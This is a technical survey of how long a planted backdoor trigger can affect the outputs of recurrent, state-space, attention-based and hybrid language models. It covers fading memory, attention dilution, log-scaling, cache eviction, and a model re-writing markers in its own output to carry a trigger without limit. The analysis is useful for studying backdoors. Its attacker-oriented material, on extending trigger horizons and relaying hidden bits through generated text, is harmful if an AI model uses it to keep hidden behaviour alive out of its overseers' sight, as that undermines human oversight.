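Wang and colleagues tested retrieval by inserting a randomly generated statement into a long document and asking the model to find it. They made the statement false so that the model couldn't answer from facts in its weights. They compared Mamba-Codestral-7B, a state-space model that accepts up to 256,000 tokens, with the transformer Mistral-7B. Mistral's accuracy stayed about the same wherever the statement was. Mamba-Codestral did better when the statement was near the end of the document than when it was near the beginning. The models differ in training as well as architecture, so training may explain part of the difference.

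In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained each architecture to classify small images from a standard set with ten classes. Each model reads an image as a sequence of 1,024 pixels and answers after the last one. The researchers then added random noise to the first or last pixels. The table shows the fraction of images each model classified correctly.

| Model | No noise | Last 32 pixels | First 32 pixels | Last 96 pixels | First 96 pixels |
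|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.674 | 0.126 | 0.658 | 0.098 | 0.647 |
| RWKV | 0.474 | 0.150 | 0.466 | 0.138 | 0.460 |
| H3 | 0.654 | 0.569 | 0.654 | 0.477 | 0.650 |
| Transformer | 0.580 | 0.535 | 0.447 | 0.431 | 0.370 |

Like Mamba, RWKV and H3 are recurrent models with decaying state. Noise on the last 32 pixels, about 3 per cent of the image, cut Mamba's accuracy to near chance (0.1), while the same noise at the start had little effect. The transformer was more sensitive to noise at the start. H3 lost much less accuracy than Mamba from noise at the end, so the strength of the bias towards recent input varies considerably among models with decaying state.

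These results are strong evidence that recent input can dominate the output, but weaker evidence that early input can't affect it. The first 32 pixels are the edge of a picture and may contain little that helps to classify it, so ordinary training may not reward a model for storing them. Training with a backdoor would, because the model has to retain an early trigger to respond to it.

### Early tokens that matter too much

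Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, found almost the opposite problem. They define *Effective Remembrance* by running a language model twice, once on the full text and once with everything before position $t$ removed, and comparing its predictions for the next token:

$$\text{EffRem}_T(t) = \frac12 \sum_{w} \bigl| q(w \mid x_0,\dots,x_T) - q(w \mid x_t,\dots,x_T) \bigr| .$$

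Here $q(w \mid \dots)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $w$. The measure is 0 when removing the early text does not change the prediction, and 1 when the two predictions have no overlap. It is an output gap for removing a whole stretch of text rather than replacing one trigger.

They applied it to the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, which had trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. On texts of 8,192 tokens, removing only the earliest tokens changed the prediction substantially. This sensitivity isn't useful long-term memory, because ordinary text rarely depends so much on its first few words, and the model's predictions also got worse on texts longer than those it had trained on.

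They attribute this to training that covered only some of the states the model could reach. Training always started from an empty state and stopped after 2,048 tokens, so the model never learned to handle the states that longer texts produce. In a smaller Mamba-2, the spread of the values in the state was almost twice as large at 8,192 tokens as at 2,048.

The remedy was to start some training texts from the model's final state from a different text. After 100 such training steps, about 0.02 per cent of the original training, the Mamba-2 models could handle 32,000 tokens, and 500 steps extended the range to 128,000. After this training, Effective Remembrance was much lower for the distant past.

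The models could still remember. In another test, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu hid a five-digit number in a long text. After they fine-tuned a 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 on texts of 2,048 tokens, with noise added to the starting state, it found the number every time in texts of 256,000 tokens. Training had made the model depend less on irrelevant early text but left it able to use an early token that mattered. The lower Effective Remembrance therefore doesn't show that a planted trigger would stop working from far back in the text.

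### How both findings can hold

Both findings can be true if a layer has a few slow channels. In a layer with 1,000 channels, for example, 997 might have a decay factor of 0.99 and three a factor of 0.999999. After 8,000 tokens, the 997 would retain about $10^{-35}$ of what they stored, and the other three would retain more than 99 per cent. Nearly all of the channels would have lost the early text, but the layer's horizon for a gap of 0.01 would be 4.6 million tokens.

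Real models have such channels. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) measured how much of the first token remains in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2. The paper shows eight heads (groups of channels that share a decay factor) from one layer, and three of them still retained more than 99 per cent of the token at around 8,000 tokens, which implies an average decay factor of about 0.999999 per token. The paper concludes that the model had never learned to forget, because 8,000 tokens are usually too few to overload its state.

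*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh et al., 2025) reports both persistent and fading memory in the same models. Mamba models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters recalled items from the beginning and end of a list better than items from the middle. A small subset of channels retained the early items, and disabling channels confirmed that this subset caused the better recall of early items. Memory for recent items followed the usual exponential decay.

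The experiments also measured different things. Finding a statement in a document requires the model to recover what the text said, while Effective Remembrance measures any change in the prediction, useful or not. Early text can change a model's output even when the model can't repeat it. A backdoor needs only one recoverable bit, so a model that can't retrieve a sentence from the start of a document may still respond to a trigger there.

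How much Mamba forgets also depends on the content of the text. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) reconstructed the input from Mamba's state and found that much more was missing for mathematical tokens, names of organizations and non-standard dialects of English. Mamba can therefore forget one trigger and keep another that is equally far back.

### Designs with and without strict decay

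Designers choose decay factors below one mainly to keep the state from growing without limit over a long text, and many recent models still use them. *Gated KalmaNet* (2025) explicitly bases its layer on a model of fading memory. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds rotations to the update so that the model can do the PARITY task, which Mamba-2 can't. Rotating the state doesn't change its magnitude, and the decay factor still shrinks it at every step.

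Other designs keep some or all of the state from decaying. Wang and colleagues fixed one of Mamba's channels at a factor of 1, to preserve the past, and another at 0, to respond only to the current token. In a test of recalling 256 pairs of items, fixing one channel at 1 raised accuracy from 36 to 56 per cent with two layers, and fixing both channels raised it from 34 to 82 per cent with four layers. The channel fixed at 1 is a running sum of everything written to it. A trigger changes that sum by the same amount however far back it is, so the channel doesn't have fading memory.

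*B'MOJO* (Zancato, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes such a channel as permanent memory with a drawback, because the stored content occupies the state and the model must process it again at every step. The channel, like an LSTM cell that only holds its value, also can't correct the drift that later writes cause.

Linear attention, a cheaper approximation of ordinary attention, uses a factor of 1 everywhere. Its state is a matrix to which each token adds the product of a key and a value, and nothing ever leaves. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Variational Linear Attention*, propose a version that first checks what the matrix already returns for the new key and then writes only the correction. In the simplest case, where the write direction is the key itself, the update is

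$$S_t = S_{t-1}\bigl(I - k_t k_t^{\top}\bigr) + v_t k_t^{\top},$$

where $S_t$ is the matrix, $v_t$ the value and $k_t$ a key of length 1. Each write erases whatever the matrix held in the direction of $k_t$ and leaves every direction at right angles to it untouched.

A trigger stored under one key therefore survives as long as later keys are at right angles to that key, so the state doesn't have fading memory on an input set that allows this. If later keys point in random directions, the trigger fades. With keys of 128 numbers, each write removes on average 1/128 of the squared difference, so the difference falls to 1 per cent after about 1,200 tokens. How long a trigger lasts depends on how often later text uses a similar key.

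Pandey and Singh also state that their update never enlarges a difference between two states. That holds when the write direction equals the key, but their full method allows other directions. If the write direction is at right angles to the key, one step can enlarge a difference by a factor of 1.6.

The table shows which designs have fading memory in the state. It uses the stricter definition from Bainier and colleagues, which requires the state to forget both its starting value and its past inputs. RetNet, GLA and Griffin are other recurrent language models, and Gated DeltaNet combines decay with the kind of corrections just described.

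| Design | What happens to the old state at each step | Fading memory in the state |
|---|---|---|
| S4, RetNet | Shrinks by fixed factors | Yes |
| Mamba, Mamba-2, GLA, Griffin, Naju | Shrinks by factors that depend on the input | Yes, if one number below 1 bounds all the factors |
| Mamba-3 | Rotates and shrinks | Yes, on the same condition |
| Gated DeltaNet | Shrinks, and new writes replace old ones | Yes, on the same condition |
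| Mamba with a channel fixed at 1 | One channel stays whole | No |
| Linear attention | Stays whole | No |
| Variational linear attention | Stays whole except where new writes replace it | No, if later keys can avoid the trigger's |

According to Lahoti and colleagues, several large models now combine Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet layers with attention layers, which give a trigger a second route to the output.

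In the last two designs, a trigger that is fully preserved in the state can still lose its effect on the output. The readouts Pandey and Singh give for both designs divide by a total over all the keys so far. That total grows with every token, so the same difference in the state typically changes the output about a thousandth as much after a million tokens as after a thousand.

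## Whether attention over an unbounded context escapes the limit

Softmax attention divides by a total that grows with every token, as do the linear-attention readouts just described. How much weight a trigger loses depends on how unevenly the head spreads its attention, and the loss is very different when attention is even than when it is concentrated on a few tokens.

### Attention to the single best match

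Suppose a hard-attention head, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token, gives the trigger a score of 5 and every other token a score of 3 or less, and that the trigger's value is 1 and all other values are 0. The output switches from 0 to 1 when the trigger appears and stays at 1. Like the peak-hold operator, the head doesn't have fading memory, and its horizon is infinite.

Hahn gives a similar example, in which a hard-attention head checks whether a string consists entirely of 1s by attending to a 0 if there is one. But because such a head gives all its weight to one token, another token can easily displace the trigger. In the first example, a single token with a score of 6 and a value of 0 would return the output to 0 for as long as it stayed in the context. More generally, Hahn proves that for any transformer with hard attention, we can fix 1 per cent of the symbols in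 a long enough string so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the others. A trigger at almost any other position would then have no effect. The infinite horizon therefore depends on the rest of the text.

### Dilution and fading

At the other extreme, a head gives every token the same logit. Each of $n$ tokens gets a weight of $1/n$, so the output is the plain average mentioned earlier. A single token has little effect on the output, but the remote past as a whole determines nearly all of it. No window of recent tokens is long enough to determine the output, so this head doesn't have fading memory either.

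The table compares the plain average with a leaky average, $h_t = 0.99\,h_{t-1} + 0.01\,x_t$, which does have fading memory. Each entry shows how far the output moves when the values listed in the first column change by 1.

| What changes | Leaky average, any long input | Plain average of 10,000 tokens | Plain average of 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest token | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
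| One token 1,000 steps back | 0.0000004 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Every token at least 1,000 steps back | 0.00004 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

*Single-token influence* is how much the output can change when one past token changes and the rest stay the same. It falls with the token's age in the leaky average, whereas the plain average causes *dilution*, in which influence falls with the length of the context regardless of the token's age.

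Dilution weakens a trigger even when it comes right before the output, if the context contains enough other text. It also limits trigger distance, because a trigger 1,000 steps back shares the context with at least 1,000 other tokens. For the plain average and a required gap of 0.01, the horizon is 99 steps. So a model can lack fading memory and still have a finite horizon for a single-token trigger.

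Repeating the trigger changes this. If it makes up 1 per cent of the text, it makes up 1 per cent of the average at any length. A head that favours the trigger can do much better. Suppose the trigger's logit is higher than every other token's by $c$, and its copies make up a share $p$ of the context. Together they get a weight of

$$\frac{p\,e^c}{p\,e^c + 1 - p},$$

which doesn't depend on $n$. With $p = 0.01$ and $c = 5$, that is 60 per cent of the attention, however long the text.

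Kawata and Suzuki (2026), in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, treat the context as a probability distribution over tokens, mixed from several documents in equal shares. They prove that a two-layer softmax transformer can learn to pick out the relevant document and make a prediction from it. The result depends on each document's share of the context, not on the context's length. But a single token's share shrinks to zero as the text grows, so the result doesn't apply to a trigger that appears only once.

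The trigger must also keep appearing. If it appears 100 times early on and then stops, its share of the attention falls as the text continues. The 100 copies have the same effect on the total weight as raising the logit of a single copy by $\ln 100$, about 4.6.

### Hahn's lemma

A full transformer has many heads, several layers and other processing in between, so dilution in one head doesn't settle the matter. Hahn proved that it carries through to the output under four assumptions:

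1. The number of layers and heads stays fixed as the input grows.
2. The token and position vectors are bounded, so no logit is ever larger than some number $A$ in size.
3. The processing between attention steps has limited gain, meaning that it can multiply a small difference by at most some fixed factor.
4. The changed symbol isn't the last one, where the model gives its answer.

Changing one symbol among $n$ then changes the final vector by at most $B/n$, where $B$ depends on the weights but not on $n$.

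The proof goes layer by layer. With logits between $-A$ and $A$, no token can get a weight above $e^{2A}/(n-1)$. After the first layer, the vector at the changed position may differ a lot, but every other vector differs by about $1/n$. In the next layer, the difference at each of those other positions includes about $1/n$ of the large difference, plus an average of the small ones. Both are of order $1/n$, so the difference at these positions stays of order $1/n$ through any fixed number of layers.

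Hahn contrasts this with recurrent networks, in which a single symbol can have a lasting effect on the state no matter how long the input is. This is nearly the opposite of the usual expectation that recurrent models, unlike transformers, must forget.

Language models differ slightly from Hahn's setting because each token attends only to earlier ones. Tokens just after an early trigger therefore attend to it within a short context and can pass its influence on to later tokens. With two layers of plain averaging over a million tokens, changing the first token moves the output by about 14 millionths, compared with one millionth in Hahn's setting. The effect still tends to zero as the context grows, but more slowly.

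The lemma is of little use at realistic context lengths because $B$ can be enormous. With logits between $-3$ and 3, two layers and one head, the constant in Hahn's proof is over $4\times10^{11}$ for a token change of size 1. The bound then falls below 0.01 only after 40 trillion tokens. This is an upper bound, so the actual influence may be far smaller.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, give a simpler bound for a single head. If the head attends over $n$ tokens and its highest and lowest logits differ by $\delta$, no token can get a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$. They prove that $\delta$ cannot exceed a fixed limit in any transformer with a finite set of possible input vectors, so in every head that covers the whole context, the weight on each token must approach zero as the context grows.

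They also measured $\delta$ in Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over heads was 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion one, but the largest values were 14.8 and 32.7. These largest values matter because a trigger needs only one suitable head. For a head with $\delta = 5.7$, the bound on any token's weight falls below 0.01 at about 30,000 tokens. For $\delta = 14.8$ this takes 260 million tokens, and for $\delta = 32.7$ it takes over $10^{16}$. The code file also contained no trigger, and a backdoored head might produce a larger $\delta$ when one appears.

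### A transformer that passes the first-symbol test

Chiang and Cholak built a small transformer that passes the first-symbol test at every length. Its first layer checks whether the symbol at position 1 is a 1. In the second layer, a single head gives position 1 a logit of $c$ and every other token a logit of 0. The value at position 1 is $+\tfrac12$ if the symbol is a 1 and $-\tfrac12$ if it is a 0, and every other value is exactly 0. The head's output is therefore positive when the first symbol is a 1 and negative otherwise. The gap between the two cases is

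$$\Delta = \frac{e^c}{e^c + n - 1},$$

where $n$ counts all the tokens, including a special one at which the model gives its answer. The table shows how long the input can be before the gap falls to a given size.

| Logit advantage $c$ | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 149 tokens | 14,700 tokens |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.2 million |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 320 million |
| 20 | 490 million | 48 billion |

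Adding 2.3 to $c$ allows an input about ten times as long, and the same rule applies to the weighted sum in an LSTM's forget gate.

Raising the readout's gain extends the horizon far more under dilution than in a contraction. Multiplying the gain by 1,000 added only 66 steps to the horizon of the contractive network with $\rho = 0.9$. Under dilution, the gap shrinks roughly as $1/n$, so the same increase makes the horizon about 1,000 times as long. An attacker can therefore extend the horizon through either the attention scores or the layers that follow.

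If the model only has to choose between yes and no, it answers correctly at every length, because the sign of its output never changes. But the probability it gives the right answer falls as the context grows, and is only 0.501 at $c = 5$ and 14,700 tokens.

That depends on every other token contributing exactly nothing, which Chiang and Cholak consider unlikely in a trained network. They also analyse a version in which the other symbols contribute their own values. That version is guaranteed to answer correctly only if $c > \ln(n-1)$. With $c = 5$, the guarantee covers strings of up to 148 symbols, since in a longer string enough opposing symbols can outweigh the first.

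The worst case needs a carefully chosen string. In random strings the 0s and 1s nearly cancel, and errors become common only at around 20,000 symbols. So an attacker who controls the text after the trigger can affect this model much more than random text does.

Trained transformers failed in the same way. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 symbols and tested them on strings of 1,000. No group was perfect, and the models trained on the shortest strings hardly did better than guessing. Models trained on shorter strings gave less attention to the first symbol of a long string. Training rewards a logit advantage large enough for the training lengths, and there is little reason for the advantage to grow further.

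Veličković and colleagues observed this in an attention head trained to find the largest item in a set. On sets of up to 16 items, the sizes used in training, it attended sharply to the right one. As they repeatedly doubled the size of the set, its attention spread out towards a plain average.

### Ways around dilution

The simplest remedy is to make the logits grow with the input. Chiang and Cholak multiply them by $\ln n$, which turns $e^c$ into $n^c$. With $c = 1$, the gap in their first-symbol transformer becomes

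$$\frac{n}{2n-1},$$

which is always above one half. The horizon for a gap of 0.5 is then infinite. With this change, transformers trained on any of the four lengths learned to classify the strings of 1,000 symbols perfectly.

*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists four versions of this remedy already in use, including one in the Qwen language models. Each multiplies attention scores by a power of $\log n$. Qwen's multiplier applies beyond the training length and is roughly $\log n / \log n_{\text{train}}$. For a model trained on contexts of 8,192 tokens and reading a million, the multiplier is about 1.53. It would raise the attention on a trigger with a logit advantage of 10 from about 2 per cent to 82 per cent.

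Chen and colleagues also show a sharp boundary in a simplified model where every token has the same similarity to every other and the multiplier is $\gamma\log n$. If $\gamma$ is too small, attention approaches a plain average as the text grows; if it is too large, each token attends only to itself. By the same algebra, the weight of a trigger whose raw score is higher than the others' by $a$ tends to 1 if $\gamma a > 1$ and to 0 if $\gamma a < 1$, so a slightly stronger match can change the horizon from finite to infinite.

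The right multiplier also depends on how many tokens in the text score close to the best one, as Hayase and Karakida (2026) show in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*. Suppose a million tokens have logits 15 below the trigger's, and another 50 have logits only 1 below. Together, the million get about a third as much attention as the trigger, while the 50 get 18 times as much. The trigger gets about 5 per cent of the attention, and nearly all the loss is due to the 50. A trigger unlike anything else in the text can therefore survive in a much longer context than one that resembles ordinary phrases.

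When Hayase and Karakida varied the power of $\log n$ in a Qwen model reading beyond its training length, its predictions were best with a power of about 2 to 2.5. In a small GPT model that learned its own multiplier for each length, a power of 0.4 or 0.5 fit the multipliers best. No single power suits every model, so we can't infer a model's horizon just from knowing that it uses $\log n$ scaling.

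Layer normalisation is another way around the lemma. It subtracts a vector's mean and divides the result by its standard deviation. If a vector contains $s$, $-s$ and zeros, the result depends on the sign of $s$ but not on its size, so dilution can shrink $s$ without changing the output. Chiang and Cholak use this to make their transformer as confident as they like at every length. Layer normalisation breaks Hahn's third assumption because its gain near zero is unlimited.

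In practice, programmers add a small constant, often $10^{-5}$, to the variance before taking its square root, to avoid dividing by zero. This limits the gain to about 316, so Hahn's lemma applies again. One such step could still make the horizon up to about 316 times as long.

A third option is to replace softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies $\alpha$-entmax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to any token whose score is too far below the highest. With $\alpha = 1.5$, a single token whose logit is 2 above all the others gets all the attention, however many others there are. For such a trigger, the head behaves like hard attention and the horizon is infinite.

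### What limits an "unbounded" context

So far we have assumed that every token stays in the cache and that every head can attend to it. Few deployed systems always work this way, and some of their restrictions bring back a fixed horizon.

Many models use a *sliding window*, in which each token attends only to the most recent few thousand tokens. Zancato and colleagues point out that whatever leaves the window is permanently lost, but with several layers, information can travel further than one window. A token between the trigger and the current position can pick up the trigger in one layer and pass it on in the next. With 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, a trigger could in principle have an effect from 131,040 steps away. Beyond that its effect is exactly zero, so the model has fading memory.

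A few tokens with global reach can remove this limit. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) describes Longformer, a transformer that combines local windows with global tokens. If a global token can attend to the trigger and later tokens can attend to the global token, the trigger's effect can reach any distance in two steps.

Some *position encodings* penalise distance. ALiBi, a scheme from 2021, subtracts a fixed amount $m$ from a token's logit for each step back. If the logits would otherwise differ by at most $\delta$, a token $\tau$ steps back gets a weight of at most $e^{\delta - m\tau}$. For a head whose values differ by at most 1, a single changed value then has a horizon of at most

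$$\frac{\delta + \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{m}.$$

This bound has the same form as the one for contractions. With $m = 1/256$, $\delta = 10$ and a required gap of 0.01, it gives about 3,700 steps for one layer. More layers can relay the trigger further, but still only over a limited distance. Rotary encodings, which are more common, don't impose such a limit, because they rotate queries and keys without changing their lengths and don't force the scores of tokens to keep falling as they age.

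A finite cache can still keep a trigger indefinitely, depending on which row it deletes when full. Oren and colleagues compare several rules for choosing that row. The simplest deletes the oldest, which amounts to a sliding window. A second rule does the same but always keeps the first few tokens, so a trigger among them is never lost. Their own rule deletes the row with the lowest attention score, whatever its age. Under this rule, a trigger stays as long as its score is never the lowest, but one that matters only to a later query might score poorly and be deleted before that query arrives.

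A finite cache also stops dilution once it reaches its size limit. In a cache of 4,096 rows, a trigger with a logit advantage of 5 keeps at least 3.5 per cent of the attention as long as its row is not deleted. In a cache that keeps every row, the trigger's share falls below that after about 4,100 tokens and continues towards zero. Deleting other old rows can therefore make a trigger's horizon infinite instead of finite.

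Hardware is becoming less of a constraint. three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) estimates that reading a million tokens would have taken over 130 terabytes of GPU memory in 2022, in addition to the model's weights. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, needs 890 megabytes. Part of the reduction comes from compressing the cache, which might blur an old trigger without deleting it.

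*Training length* doesn't set a fixed horizon either. A model run on inputs far longer than those it trained on may attend badly, as Chiang and Cholak's models did, but it doesn't lose access to old tokens at a particular distance. The table summarises these cases for a trigger that appears once.

| Design | What happens to an old trigger | Fixed horizon? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over everything, bounded logits | Its share shrinks as the context grows | Yes, but possibly billions of tokens |
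| Logits scaled by $\log n$ | Its share can stay large | No, if its score leads by enough |
| Sliding window in every layer | It drops out of reach | Yes, at most layers × window |
| Distance penalty in every head | Its share falls exponentially | Yes |
| Cache that deletes the oldest row | It drops out of reach | Yes, at most layers × cache size |
| Cache that always keeps the first tokens | It stays if it came first | No, for a trigger at the start |
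| Cache that deletes the lowest-scoring row | It stays while it outscores another row | No |
| Reading beyond the training length | Attention to it becomes less reliable | No |

### One bit in a flip-flop

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) gave good evidence that transformers had trouble keeping a single bit. The researchers trained small models on 512-symbol strings made of three kinds of instruction, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" does nothing, and "read" must be followed by the bit most recently written. In training, 80 per cent of the instructions were "ignore". The researchers then tested the models on sparser strings, with 98 per cent "ignore", and on denser ones, with 10 per cent.

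A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 training runs. Transformers, with 20 times as much training, made occasional errors on both kinds of string, and the number varied greatly between runs. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to look for a way to eliminate these errors. Training them to attend more sharply cut errors by a factor of ten. Including the rare kinds of string in the training data worked best, but only 6 of 25 models trained this way made no detectable error.

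Dilution may explain some of the errors on sparse strings, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the models also made mistakes on dense strings, where the right bit is usually only a few symbols back. Some heads attended sharply to the wrong "write". The flip-flop task requires a model to find the *latest* of many similar instructions, whereas a simple trigger detector only has to detect whether the trigger is present, so the errors are weaker evidence about triggers than they first appear. The LSTM's perfect score also covers only 512 symbols, far short of the distances at which Oliva and Lago-Fernández saw LSTMs fail.

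### Finding one fact in a million tokens

Larger models have since become much better at using distant text, though unevenly. Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, caution that a model may accept long inputs without using them well. Chroma tested 18 models of the 2025 generation, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Many of these models had nearly perfect scores on the standard "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model must find one known sentence in a long document.

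Tests with several similar needles are harder. In one, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the answer to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports March 2026 scores of 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 per cent on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens. Simon Willison notes that later in the year GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 per cent in that range on OpenAI's eight-needle test, and 100 per cent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens.

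In *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), Subquadratic announced a model with sparse attention that accepts 4 million tokens. At that length, the model scored 92.6 per cent on RULER, a set of tests that includes retrieval and following a chain of facts.

These scores are consistent with how softmax dilutes attention. If all the other tokens have equal logits, a token needs a logit advantage of 13.8 to get half the attention among a million tokens, and 15.2 among 4 million. Heads in the Gemma models already had logit differences of 14.8 and 32.7. The retrieval scores are for whole systems, which may use windows, scaling or sparse attention, so they can't show how much plain softmax contributes. But they do show that current systems can use one passage a million tokens back despite distance and dilution.

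Distraction still matters in harder cases. Without changing the language model, *UNREAL* (Ginsburg, 2026) used the model's own internal representations to select relevant passages and removed the rest before the model answered. On NoLiMa, a test whose questions share few words with the facts they ask about, accuracy at 128,000 tokens rose from 1.0 to 24.8 per cent. The score on another test rose by only about 5 points at 256,000 tokens. Other text in the context therefore accounted for some of the failures on NoLiMa, but the model still got about three quarters of the questions wrong after that text was removed.

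Responding to a backdoor trigger is easier than passing either test. Training can build a query for the trigger into the weights, so the model doesn't have to work out from a question what to look for. It also doesn't have to reproduce any text. A model that fails NoLiMa at 128,000 tokens might therefore still respond to a distinctive trigger at that distance.

### Models with both kinds of layer

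In a hybrid model, a trigger can reach the output through the recurrent state or through attention, so whichever route reaches further back sets the horizon. Jamba combines Mamba layers with attention over the whole context. Its attention layers can still access the trigger's own row, however fast the state in its Mamba layers decays. Griffin combines a decaying recurrent state with windowed attention, which limits both routes. It therefore has fading memory as long as a single number below 1 bounds all its decay factors.

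Combining the two kinds of layer can also make a trigger easier to retrieve. Suppose a recurrent layer detects the trigger and retains it for 1,000 tokens. During that time it can mark the key of every token, which gives the attention layer above 1,000 marked rows to attend to instead of one. With a logit advantage of 5 in a context of a million tokens, a single marked row would get about 0.015 per cent of the attention, while 1,000 marked rows would together get about 13 per cent.

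Zancato and colleagues designed their hybrid, B'MOJO, to keep exact copies of selected old tokens. It has a fading state, a window of recent tokens and a separate store. A token goes into the store if the fading state predicted it badly, and the attention layer can read it at any later time. In their 2024 experiments, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, B'MOJO recalled paired items better than earlier state-space models and hybrids. It also worked consistently on texts of 32,000 tokens after training on texts of at most 8,000.

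An attacker usually wants a trigger that rarely occurs by accident, and rare phrases are hard to predict. This selection rule could therefore make B'MOJO more likely to keep the trigger than the ordinary text around it.

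## When a model's own output carries the memory

The bounds so far compare two inputs that differ in the trigger and are identical afterward. This assumption is reasonable when the input comes from outside, such as sensor readings or a document someone else wrote. But a language model takes every token it generates as input, and an agent rereads its own notes and code. If the trigger changes one word of the output, that word becomes part of the input, and the two inputs are no longer identical after the trigger. The bounds still hold, but distance must now be measured from the most recent difference between the inputs, which may come long after the trigger.

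### A loop around a forgetful model

Consider an operator with two inputs, $u_t$ and $v_t$, that outputs the larger one:

$$y_t = \max(u_t, v_t).$$

It has no memory at all. Now connect its output to its second input with a delay of one step, so that $v_t = y_{t-1}$. The result is

$$y_t = \max(u_t, y_{t-1}),$$

which is the peak-hold operator, so a single 1 from outside keeps the output at 1 forever. The operator itself hasn't changed, and it still has fading memory as a function of everything it reads. The loop as a whole, as a function of the outside input alone, does not.

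A language model can form the same kind of loop through its text. Suppose each new token depends only on the last $W$ tokens, and the model always writes a new marker before the trigger or the latest marker leaves that window. If the trigger is at position 0, the first marker comes by position $W$, the next by position $2W$, and so on. With a window of 4,096 tokens, 244 markers are enough to carry the bit across a million tokens. The latest marker is always in the window, so the model can act on the trigger at any distance.

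The chain breaks if $W$ or more tokens of outside text arrive before the model can write again, for example when a user pastes in a long document.

Repeated markers help other designs too. A contractive network that can detect a marker 50 steps back can carry the bit indefinitely by writing a marker every 50 steps. In a transformer with full attention, repeated markers avoid dilution just as a repeated trigger does. With a logit advantage of 10, markers written every 1,000 tokens together get about 96 per cent of the attention, however long the text becomes.

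### Why a token doesn't fade

The signal doesn't weaken with each repetition, even though a marker near the far end of the window may affect the model's scores only weakly. The model has to choose a token, so if the marker scores highest, even by a narrow margin, the model writes it and the next window contains it at full strength. By contrast, a number that lost 1 per cent each time round the loop would shrink to 0.00004 of its original size after a thousand rounds.

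*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares models that write out their reasoning in tokens with models that feed a vector of internal values straight back as the next input. If a model of the first kind always picks the top-scoring token, an internal error too small to change the choice disappears completely. The paper calls this a "discretization-reset". The protection depends on the top token's logit lead over the runner-up. A token with a probability of 0.99 leads by at least 4.6, while one with a probability of 0.6 may lead by only 0.4.

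When a model feeds vectors back, errors carry over. Suppose each step multiplies existing errors by $L$ and adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each of $d$ numbers. After $M$ steps the expected squared error is

$$\frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}\,d\sigma^2 .$$

If $L$ is below 1, the error levels off, but a trigger's effect shrinks as $L^M$. If $L$ is 1, the trigger's effect survives, but the squared error grows in proportion to the number of steps. Choosing a token or using a latch inside the state avoids this trade-off, because both return the signal to a standard value.

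The experiments fit this account. When the researchers added noise to a small GPT-2 model that reasoned in tokens to solve arithmetic word problems, its accuracy stayed flat until the noise reached a certain level, then dropped sharply. A version that fed vectors back lost accuracy with even the smallest amounts of noise. Because the noise was added at different points in the two models, how their accuracy changed as noise increased is better evidence than their accuracy at any given noise level. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, where a mixed design that writes out only some of its reasoning withstood noise better than reasoning entirely in vectors. Neither paper tested triggers, but a marker benefits from the same correction.

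### Fading-memory circuits with feedback

Maass, Joshi and Sontag (2007), in *Computational Aspects of Feedback in Neural Circuits*, worked out in general what feedback adds to a system with fading memory. The models of brain tissue they studied could use information from only the last 200 to 300 milliseconds, too short for many things brains do. They added a function with no memory of its own, which computes a signal from the circuit's current state and input and sends that signal back in as input.

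A leaky filter shows why this can work. Let $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + v_t$, and let the feedback supply the missing tenth, so that $v_t = 0.1\,h_{t-1} + u_t$. Then

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + u_t,$$

and the filter never forgets anything.

Their first theorem, which is in continuous time, goes much further. It covers a large class of systems, including any set of $n$ leaky filters that run side by side with different decay rates and all receive the same feedback. With a suitable feedback function and a suitable readout, also without memory, such a system can reproduce the behaviour of any equation of the form

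$$z^{(n)} = G\bigl(z, z', \dots, z^{(n-1)}\bigr) + u,$$

where $u$ is the outside input, $z$ is the output, the primes and $(n)$ denote rates of change, and $G$ is any smooth function. With several feedback signals, these systems can simulate any digital computer, even one with unlimited memory. Only the feedback and the readout depend on the task.

That theorem requires perfect precision. If the feedback in the leaky filter is 0.099 instead of 0.1, the stored value halves about every 693 steps, and if it is 0.101, the value doubles about as often. Maass and colleagues note that imperfect feedback or other noise reduces the memory to a finite number of bits.

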